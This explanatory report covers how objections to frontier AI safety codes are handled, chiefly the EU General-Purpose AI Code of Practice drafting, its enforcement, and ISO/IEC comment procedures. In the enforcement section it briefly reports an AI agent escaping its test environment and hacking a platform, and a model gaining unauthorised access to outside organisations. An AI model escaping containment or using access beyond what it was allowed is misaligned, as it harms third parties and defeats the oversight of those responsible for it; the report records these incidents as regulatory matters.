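# Handling objections to frontier AI safety codes: what standards bodies and regulators do with comments

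## What a frontier AI safety code is and why objections to it need a procedure

A frontier AI safety code sets out, in practical terms, how developers of the most capable AI models should assess and reduce severe risks. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can do at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Which models count as frontier changes over time, since a model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later.

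Lawmakers need a more precise definition than that. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The developer then has extra duties, which *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists as model evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity. Training compute is easy for a regulator to count, but it is only a rough proxy for capability and a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

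Frontier AI safety codes address very large harms with little or no track record. The EU's code names four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. With almost no accident statistics to go on, competent people disagree about how likely each harm is, which tests would detect it and what a precaution is worth. Almost any clause precise enough to be useful will therefore draw informed objections.

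### Between a company's policy and a statute

Developers wrote the first rules of this kind for themselves. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks usually consist of "if-then commitments", a structure formalised by Holden Karnofsky, under which given protections must be in place if a model has a given dangerous capability. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and the policies later informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York.

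This is self-regulation, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as participants setting the standards and relying on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms to enforce them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially because pausing development costs so much, and that they therefore need internal auditors. An outsider who objects to a clause can write to the company, but the company doesn't have to reply.

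A statute binds every developer it covers, whether or not the developer agrees. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). People who object to a statute can lobby legislators, vote against them or go to court. But legislatures amend statutes slowly, so they tend to write them in general terms. The AI Act, for example, requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify which tests to run, how often, or what result should hold back a release.

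A code can fill that gap through co-regulation, in which industry or experts write the detailed rules and a public authority approves, enforces or can replace them. Under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, for example, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, may invite developers to help draw up a code, and civil society groups, academics and independent experts may support the work. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the Act's obligations, a task the EU gave it in a 2026 amendment. Adherence is voluntary, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, but a developer that does not adhere must show by other means that it obeys the law.

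The arrangement includes a backstop, which is a public authority's power to impose its own rule if the joint process fails. Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, continental governments long distrusted industry codes and reconsidered partly because a regulatory backstop was added in consumer law. A backstop does not guarantee that a code will work. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, called the EU code the first major effort to turn AI safety principles into enforceable measures, and thought its success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

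Co-regulation gives people who object to a code few ways to influence its drafters. The drafters aren't elected, so voters can't remove them, and they don't own the models, so customers and investors can't put pressure on them. Most outsiders can only submit written comments, and the effect of those comments depends on the procedure for handling them.

### One comment, from submission to ruling

Suppose clause 12 of a draft code reads, "The developer shall test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release." The drafting group allows four weeks for comments. On the ninth day, a university microbiologist writes in to say that developers keep changing a model after release, by training it further or by connecting it to new tools, such as a web browser or software that runs laboratory equipment. A model that passed its tests in March could do much more by September without counting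 as "new". The microbiologist proposes adding the words "and after every later change to the model or its tools". This message is a comment, meaning a written objection or proposed change to a draft, submitted within a set period.

The secretariat first records the objection as number 212, with the clause, the argument, the proposed wording and the commenter's name and employer, and publishes the entry. Thirty-one other people have made the same point, so the secretariat links their submissions to number 212, and the drafters need to answer the argument only once. A developer has complained that any duty to retest would end its weekly updates, and this becomes number 240, against the same clause. Because both objections are on a public list, the drafters cannot drop either one unnoticed.

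The drafters' second job is to answer each comment with a disposition, which is a recorded decision (accepted, accepted in part, rejected or postponed) and the reason for it. They accept number 212 in part. The clause will require new tests after further training, but not after a change of tools, because developers change tools almost daily and a full round of tests takes weeks. The microbiologist can dispute that reason, which would not be possible if the drafters had written only "noted".

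The microbiologist disputes it, which begins the third job, escalation, in which an unresolved objection goes to a higher body by appeal, complaint or court case. The microbiologist now concedes that most tool changes are harmless, but argues that a few give a model a new way of acting in the world and that a short test would be enough for those. The appeal goes to three people who took no part in the drafting. They judge only whether the drafters answered the objection, not the biology. They find that the drafters dealt with "all tools" and never considered "a few tools", so they send the point back and give the drafters fourteen days to reply.

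The drafters are split, so the question passes to the public authority that must approve the code. The authority rules that a developer must run a short test before connecting a model to a tool that lets it act in a new way, such as operating laboratory equipment. It publishes its reasons and closes objection 212. The rest of the code, including the undisputed part of clause 12, had already taken effect during the appeal.

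This whole process is called comment resolution. Neither side got what it asked for, but each can find out why, and whoever revises the code next can start from the recorded reasons. The example also shows the difference between two kinds of appeal. A panel that checks only whether the drafters gave a proper answer can work fast and needs little technical knowledge, but it has to let a well-argued mistake stand. A body that rules on the substance can correct the mistake if it has the expertise, but it gives every losing commenter a reason to try again.

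### What makes a code legitimate

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, describes legitimacy in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) as a shared belief that creates an obligation to comply with a policy even when it goes against one's own interests and even when one could easily escape the penalty. The more important the interests a policy harms, the stronger the justification it needs. Both conditions apply to a frontier AI code. It may hold back a product in which a company has invested heavily, and it could be easy to evade because the company knows far more about its own model than any inspector does.

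Scharpf finds two sources of this belief in modern democracies. Input legitimacy, "government by the people", comes from trust that the process responds to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, "government for the people", comes from trust that the resulting policies solve common problems. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought this pair left out what happens between input and output. Her *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how efficient and transparent the process is, whether the people in it answer for their decisions, and how open it is to organised interests. Much of the scholarship, including *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), treats throughput legitimacy as another term for procedural legitimacy.

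The scheme has to be narrowed slightly to fit a code, which has no electorate. Input is who takes part and on whose behalf, throughput is how the drafters handle what they receive, and output is whether the code reduces the risks. Schmidt acknowledges that the boundaries between the three are loose, since a civil society group's views may count as input when it speaks for its constituency, as throughput when it works inside the decision process, and as output when its recommendation becomes policy. Comment 212 went through roughly all three.

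Scharpf holds that, in national democracies at least, strength in one dimension, such as results, cannot fully make up for weakness in another, such as process. Schmidt emphasizes that the dimensions affect one another, so improving one may raise or lower the others. Comment handling can have either effect. The microbiologist knew something the drafters had overlooked, and answering that comment properly improved the clause, but answering ten thousand comments properly might have delayed it by two years.

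### The WTO's six principles

For rules that cross borders, governments have agreed a more concrete checklist. The World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, where member governments deal with product rules that hinder trade, adopted six principles for developing international standards in 2000. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, consider this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years, and traced its influence through 260 regional trade agreements. The principles have practical weight because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers gives international standards a special status, and the principles help to settle which standards qualify. ISO/IEC (2026), the two large international standards organisations, name them at the front of their joint rules of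 procedure:

1. Transparency: interested parties can see the proposals and have time to comment on them.
2. Openness: bodies from all WTO members can take part, without discrimination.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
4. Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet real regulatory and market needs and keep up with science and technology.
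5. Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
6. Development dimension: developing countries get a real chance to participate.

The principles are meant for bodies that write international standards, so they may not cover the groups that draft AI safety codes. They are still useful for judging a code, partly because they can conflict. Seeking consensus takes time, but in a fast-moving field a document must be finished quickly to be relevant. ISO and IEC reduce this conflict by defining consensus so that it does not require unanimity.

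### Two ways to get stuck

Paralysis occurs when objections keep a code from being adopted or updated while the risks it addresses change. It has two forms, and a measure that resolves one may not resolve the other.

The first is delay, which can happen without anyone intending it. If drafters receive a thousand comments and spend half an hour on each, they will have used 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks for one person, before holding a single meeting about the hard ones. Each new draft may bring another thousand. Meanwhile, the old version stays in force or, if the code is the first of its kind, there is no code in force. Grouping similar comments, setting deadlines, and limiting later rounds to the changed text all help.

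The second is a blocking minority, a group too small to pass its own code but large enough to stop everyone else's. If thirty developers vote and adoption takes two thirds, eleven of them can block it indefinitely. Scharpf describes a general trade-off in which safeguards against the abuse of power usually add veto positions, and so reduce the capacity to act. He contrasts Britain, where a government meets few institutional obstacles, with Germany, where multiple vetoes have made reform very difficult.

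A deadline alone will not make a blocking minority compromise, and may even help it if missing the date means there is no code. Missing the deadline has to lead to some other outcome, which is why Article 56 paired its date with the Commission's power to write the rules. Even then, the threat works only on developers who expect the Commission's rules to be worse for them than the code and who believe the Commission could produce them.

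### Questions for every case

Bodies that write technical rules have met these problems in quite different settings: the EU's AI code, international standards, European standards, internet protocols, US federal regulation, the reliability rules of the US power grid and Australia's codes for online safety. The same seven questions apply to each.

1. Who may comment? A process can be open to anyone, or only to members, national delegations or invited participants, and a formal right to comment means little to a group that cannot spare the staff.
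2. Does each comment get a reasoned answer? Some bodies reply to every comment individually, some answer only the important ones, and some publish a general summary.
3. Who decides? It may be the drafters themselves, a chair who judges the state of agreement, a vote or a public authority.
4. What deadline applies, and what happens if the body misses it?
5. Who hears appeals? It matters whether the people who hear them had a hand in the original decision, and whether they can rule on the substance or only on the procedure.
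6. Does work continue during an appeal? If it stops, an appeal becomes a cheap means of delay. If it continues, the appellant may win after the rule has already taken hold.
7. What happens to comments left over? On the day of adoption some will still be open, and the body can drop them, answer them afterwards or carry them into the next revision.

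## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: how comments from about a thousand participants were handled

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") came out on 10 July 2025, less than a year after the AI Office invited people to help draw it up. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of a general-purpose model. Its third chapter, on safety and security, is a frontier AI safety code for the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. Thirteen outside experts wrote the text while nearly a thousand participants commented on it. The experts finished so quickly partly because they used the comments to write the next draft and did not rule on each one separately.

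### Who could comment, and how

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and consulted the public on the Code's content at about the same time. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an account of the drafting. They came from companies that develop models, companies that build products on them, copyright holders, campaign groups and universities. Member states sent representatives, and public bodies from outside the EU came as observers.

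Applications to take part were open only during the call. Only accepted participants could comment on the drafts through the official survey, and the AI Office warned that it would discard answers from anyone else. Each organisation could submit one answer, which its contact person had to compile from colleagues' views.

The participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, one with assessing systemic risks, one with reducing those risks by technical means, and one with governing them inside companies. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. Those chosen included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs decided what went into the text, with legal advice and organisational support from the AI Office, and participants did not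 vote on it.

The three rounds ran in much the same way. The chairs published a draft and discussed it in online working-group meetings, where participants could speak, ask questions and answer live polls. They could also send written comments, normally within two weeks. The chairs met model developers in separate workshops and briefed the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, before writing the next draft. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third was planned for the week of 17 February 2025 but came out on 11 March.

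In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs reported 427 submissions to the opening consultation and 354 on the first draft. When the Commission announced the third draft, it did not give the number of submissions on the second.

The form for commenting on the first draft of the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was very long. For each measure and sub-measure, a participant could pick one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". Three text boxes followed, for reasons, suggested changes and a key performance indicator (KPI), meaning a measurable sign that a developer was doing what the measure required. The design usefully tied every comment to a clause, as the microbiologist's objection was tied to clause 12, and let the chairs count opinions as well as read them.

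The comment form also gave some subjects far more room than others. The copyright part had fifteen measures and sub-measures, each with three boxes of 2,000 characters, so one commenter could write up to 90,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 words. The list of systemic risks had fifteen boxes of 500 characters, about 80 words each, for a total of 7,500 characters. Someone who thought the list left out a catastrophic risk had to make the case in a short paragraph or attach a document at the end.

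Comments on the first draft closed at noon on 28 November, and the second draft came out three weeks later. If the thirteen experts divided the comment forms evenly, each had 27 to read in that time, some with dozens of boxes filled in, while also rewriting the text.

### What commenters got back

Commission descriptions of the procedure mention only collective responses to participants, not individual replies. After the first round, the chairs presented a summary of the working-group discussions to the plenary, and the AI Office promised to share minutes of the developer workshops with every participant, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Otherwise, the chairs responded to comments through the next draft and its opening statement.

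In their opening statement to the second draft, the chairs wrote that the feedback had led to substantial changes. They set out the principles they were following, such as making duties proportionate to the risk and to the size of the company. They warned that a suggestion they had adopted might still be dropped later, and that if a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet".

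A participant whose proposal was missing from the draft could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it, postponed it or not yet considered it. The AI Office kept the survey responses confidential, so participants also could not check whether others had made the same point. Publication of the final Code on 10 July 2025 closed all remaining objections.

Answering the comments more fully would have taken a lot of time. If each of the 354 forms raised ten separate points and each reply took ten minutes, the replies would have taken 590 hours, or about 45 hours for each expert, in a three-week window. Grouping identical points would have cut this a good deal, and the AI Office could have published grouped answers after July, when there was less time pressure. The chairs instead put their reasoning into the draft, which helps readers understand a clause but doesn't explain why the chairs rejected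 an alternative to it.

### Two points followed through the drafts

The KPIs are the clearest case of participants doing work that came to nothing. The AI Office asked commenters on the first draft to propose one for each measure. The chairs put trial KPIs into the second draft, "strongly" encouraged comments on them and said they expected to include more detailed ones in the final Code. They saw the KPIs as important for tracking the protections that developers put in place under if-then commitments.

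The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators (KPIs). The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version. There are decent arguments for leaving them out. A fixed number can go out of date within months, and a company can meet the number while missing its purpose, a danger the chairs had raised in the second draft. But a code without KPIs leaves more to the judgment of its enforcers, and participants who had spent two rounds proposing indicators learned the result from a couple of sentences in an introduction.

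The list of systemic risks was Measure 6 in the first draft, and the AI Office asked which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The chairs then reorganised the whole document, and the list became Commitment 3 in the second draft, so anyone following up a comment first had to find where the clause had moved.

By the third draft, assessing risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, had become optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that belonged to three of the working groups, called this unacceptable and contrary to Article 56 of the AI Act. It asked the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". The final Code requires every signatory to assess the four risks named earlier. Fundamental rights are not on that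 list, but they are among the areas to consider when developers look for other systemic risks, which they must also do.

A year later, just before enforcement began, the Commission described the systemic risks covered by its rules as the same four plus "threats to fundamental rights", ChinaTechNews reported in *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). The two lists are compatible because the Commission enforces the Act, which defines systemic risk more broadly than the Code's list. Even so, the CAIDP had raised a serious legal question, and a recorded reason for the chairs' choice would now help developers as well as the objectors.

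### Two complaints about access

People on opposite sides complained that the process was tilted against them. In November 2024 Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at the technology law firm Wilson Sonsini, wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that model developers made up only about 4% of participants. They noted that the Act gives other stakeholders only a supporting role, and argued that developers deserved a more prominent one because they knew the technology and would have to apply the Code. They also thought the chairs were too academic, and objected that the opening consultation had raised matters beyond the Act's core duties, such as compulsory third-party audits.

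Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, made the opposite complaint in a spring 2025 report based on interviews and lobbying papers. They said that big technology companies had used "structural advantages" to weaken the rules on advanced AI. Their main evidence was that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, attended developer workshops with the chairs. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet's article for Euronews, reports their complaint that civil society groups, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to upvoting questions by emoji on an online platform.

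Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said everybody could take part on equal terms and "through the same channels". The denial is arguable, but the claim about equal terms and channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the drafting, in which developers, as the Code's main addressees, attended dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. The chairs seem to have noticed this difference in access. They planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream firms during the third round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but by then the KPIs had been dropped and the structure was settled.

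Both complaints can be right about the facts. Developers were a small minority of participants, but that mattered little because nobody voted, and an hour with the chairs probably had more influence than another dozen survey forms. There is a fair argument for technical meetings with the firms that must carry out the rules, provided that everyone else can see what the firms said, which is why the promise to share minutes mattered. Submissions were confidential and there is no record of decisions on them, so outsiders cannot match a change in a clause to the comment that prompted it. As a result, neither the campaigners nor the Commission could show whether the meetings had changed the text.

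Both camps also distrusted the consultants. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to help with the drafting. Padova and Thess had already warned that it would be wrong to let outside firms pre-screen participants' comments and draw conclusions from them. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* describes the complaint as concerning conflicts of interest, not the workshops. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies deploy Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to the Accenture group, which sells generative AI services. The complaint did not delay the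 Code, which the Commission published on 10 July.

### Article 56 and the missed deadline

Article 56 of the AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If the Code could not be finished by 2 August, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law.

The chairs missed the May date by ten weeks. The Act set no penalty for missing it, and the AI Office emailed participants that the text would appear before August, when developers' legal duties began. The Code was under political pressure during the delay. The US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose it, copyright holders said the drafts conflicted with copyright law, and technology companies found them too restrictive. The Code came out 23 days before the August date, and the Commission never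 had to use its backstop.

The Code's legal status was still unsettled when it was published. Under Article 56 as it then stood, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether the Code covered the Act's obligations and publish the result. The Commission and the Board found it adequate. The Commission may also approve a code by an implementing act, which gives it "general validity" across the EU. This step is optional, and in early 2026 the Ombudsman was still asking the Commission how it would decide whether to take it.

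The Commission's AI Office picked the chairs, organised the meetings, gave legal advice and helped judge the result, and it now enforces the law that the Code explains. The chairs' independence protected the text from direct control by officials. But because the AI Office had all these roles, an objector who thought the chairs had ignored a good argument had no separate body to appeal to within the process.

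Article 56 also makes the AI Office responsible for review, directing it to encourage and facilitate changes to the Code as technology and standards develop. The Act does not give participants the power to start a review. In the second draft, the chairs described the Code as a possible bridge until European technical standards for these models exist, and they attached recommendations on future reviews to the third draft.

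### Who signed and who refused

The Commission listed 26 companies as the first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

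Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three major Chinese developers, had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

When it invited developers to sign the Code, the European Commission (2025) explained that for signatories it concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable and cuts paperwork.

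Only developers can escalate an objection by refusing to sign the Code. A campaign group that dislikes the final text can publish a statement, but if enough large developers decline to sign, the Code fails. Padova and Thess made this point openly in 2024, when they warned that a code without practical value to developers could "remain a piece of paper". The chairs must have known this, and the number of participants does not measure that kind of influence. The influence also has limits, since Meta's refusal changed neither the text nor Meta's obligations under the Act.

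### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

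The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers to have signed the Code by then or to have met the content of its three chapters in another way. Some questions went only to the developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models in use. More than thirty companies also received questions about copyright. A company that does not answer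 gets a second request and can then face a fine.

During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

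The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, also contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken containment and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

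Alongside enforcement, the AI Office opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Outsiders can use these channels to send information to the regulator, but the channels do not reopen the wording of the Code.

### Changing the Code's meaning without changing its text

In its first sixteen months the Code changed mainly through interpretation, and the Commission did not replace the July 2025 text. Much of the discussion takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which the signatories set up to keep the application of the Code consistent.

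According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk clauses" at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. Under such a clause, a company reserves the right to change its own safety approach if a competitor releases a more capable and possibly unsafe model. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Members also discussed how evidence from a model's use after release could inform risk assessments, and what developers must publish about the software that collects web pages for training.

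Those are substantive questions about what the Code requires, and a biosecurity researcher or copyright holder who commented on all three drafts has no seat in a body made up of signatories. This arrangement is practical, since the participating companies must apply the answers and the AI Office can give them quickly. But it repeats the imbalance that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained of, at a stage when the details matter more.

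Some of the clarification is public. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, covers only Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It examines the commitment's ordinary meaning, purpose and surrounding law, compares practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where clarification is most needed. That measure requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

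The second draft already contained a commitment on the same subject, number 14. In that draft, the chairs admitted that they had spent more time refining individual provisions than making the whole easy to understand. A published list of commenters' questions about the clause, with answers, would plausibly have done part of this work fifteen months earlier.

External evaluation is following a similar path. Lawyers writing for the IAPP argued that compulsory third-party audits should be outside the Code's scope, but the second draft included external risk assessment as Commitment 16, and Virkkunen's questions in August 2026 covered outside evaluators' access to models. The AI Office has since asked for expert input on evaluations by assessors embedded in companies, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop. Such a workshop lets outsiders contribute again, though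 on practice under the Code and not on its wording.

### The energy-data inquiry

Interpretation cannot resolve an objection that the Code contradicts the Act. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development, but the Code exempts them in certain circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, argued that this exemption for missing energy data violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

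Lagodinsky first asked the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission answered that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not rule on or amend single elements. Lagodinsky also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. In October 2025 he went to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

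According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, Anjinho asked the Commission to address the energy clause, explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements, and say what reasoning it would apply to an implementing act. She closed the case in October 2026. The Ombudsman's findings do not bind the Commission, so such an inquiry could at most press it for reasons and recommend a change.

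The Commission's position affects more than energy data. If it can only accept or reject the whole Code, a single faulty clause will nearly always remain, because no sensible authority would strike down the safety rules for frontier models over an energy exemption. The experts who wrote the clause have finished their work, and only the AI Office can start a review. In the clause 12 example, by contrast, the authority could rule on the one disputed point while the rest of the code took effect. Lagodinsky, an elected lawmaker with a specific objection to the text, needed about a year and a complaint to an outside body to pursue a question that a register of objections might have settled during drafting.

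### The labelling code

In November 2025 the Commission began work on another code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. It helps companies comply with Article 50, which requires them to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The method was largely the same. Working groups drafted the text, and their representatives reported on progress to a committee of the European Parliament. As with the earlier code, signing is voluntary and signatories may rely on the text to demonstrate compliance, according to *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

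There is no public sign that the drafters of the labelling code handled comments differently, for example by publishing a register of objections or a reasoned decision on each. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July 2026. That is about eight times as many as had signed the Code for general-purpose models, but the comparison overstates the newer code's relative support, because many firms run chatbots or publish AI-made images and only a few develop general-purpose models.

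## ISO and IEC: a reply to every comment, and the Office Open XML dispute

The chairs of the EU Code answered commenters collectively, through the next draft and its opening statement. By contrast, committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) must respond to every comment they receive. IEC covers electrical and electronic engineering, and ISO covers most other fields. The 2026 edition of their joint rules of procedure, the Directives, is the 21st and the first to apply a single set of rules to the technical work of both organisations. European standards bodies follow a variant of the Directives.

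A duty to reply to every comment is manageable when a draft draws a few hundred. In 2007 Microsoft's Office Open XML file format drew about 3,500, and the way ISO and IEC handled them led to four formal appeals.

### Who takes part

Only national standards bodies vote, and each country has one vote. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which commits it to active work, or as an observer. Participating members carry extra weight in the ballots. Outside organisations with an approved link to the committee, called liaisons, can comment on drafts and send experts but cannot vote.

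An individual who objects to a draft must first persuade a national body to take up the objection. The microbiologist who wrote in about clause 12 could not have sent comment 212 to an ISO committee directly. A national institute would have had to submit it, after weighing it against the views of that country's companies, laboratories and ministries. This spares the committee from reading the same point thirty times, but a good objection may not get past the national body.

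Outsiders cannot watch the committee's meetings either. ISO/IEC bar journalists from all meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on what others said. Only the committee's leaders may talk to the press about the agreement reached, as part of an official press activity. If the committee manager records a meeting, the recording is confidential and the manager must destroy it once the members have approved the minutes.

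### The committee draft

Each project begins with a vote on whether to do the work. A working group of experts then writes a draft, and once they agree on it, the committee's secretariat sends it to the members as a committee draft. Members should raise their objections at this stage. They have eight weeks to comment by default, and the chair can allow up to sixteen.

Within four weeks of the closing date, the secretariat circulates a compilation of all the comments with a proposal for the next step. It can propose discussing them at a meeting, issuing a revised draft, or moving on to the enquiry, when every national body votes. If it proposes a revised draft or an enquiry, the compilation must show how it has acted on each comment. Two participating members can force a meeting by objecting to the proposal within eight weeks. If the meeting does not produce agreement, the secretariat has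 twelve weeks to issue another committee draft, and the cycle repeats until the members agree or give up.

The compilation resembles the register of objections in the clause 12 example. A national body can look up its own comment and see what happened to it, which participants in the EU process could not do. But at this stage ISO/IEC require only an action on each comment, and after the enquiry vote only the secretariat's "observations" on each. A committee that wrote "not accepted" against a comment without giving a reason would arguably have responded to it.

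The chair can skip the committee draft if the working group's experts agree on the text. The Directives advise against this where it could compromise consensus or the quality of the document.

### Consensus and sustained opposition

The chair decides when the members have reached consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity.

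An objection counts as "sustained opposition" only if someone voices it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide case by case what the interests concerned are. Three countries out of thirty might be an important part of them if their firms make most of the product, but not if their firms make none.

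When a member declares sustained opposition, the leaders first judge whether it meets this definition. If it does not, they record the objection and continue. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. They may conclude that satisfying the objection would destroy the agreement on the rest of the document, then record it and continue. The objector can then appeal.

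Under the ISO and IEC rule, an objector can make the committee spend time on an objection and record any refusal to accept it, but cannot stop the project. A veto would let a minority, or even a single firm that already dominates the market, block a common standard permanently. Under a simple majority vote, the larger side could ignore a sound objection from the start.

The weakness is that the same leaders judge both whether the opposition counts and whether they have tried hard enough to resolve it. As a partial check, when consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may decide whether it goes forward. A committee that cannot resolve its technical disputes in time can also publish a Technical Specification, a provisional document that needs the support of two thirds of the participating members voting. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications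 on the same subject, so the losing side can publish its own if it gets enough votes.

### The enquiry vote

National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. Each can vote for it, vote against it or abstain, and can attach comments. A body cannot make a vote in favour conditional on a change. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it must vote against and give technical reasons. If those reasons are not clearly technical, the committee manager has to contact the body within two weeks, and a dispute between them goes to the technical management board, which oversees all of the organisation's committees.

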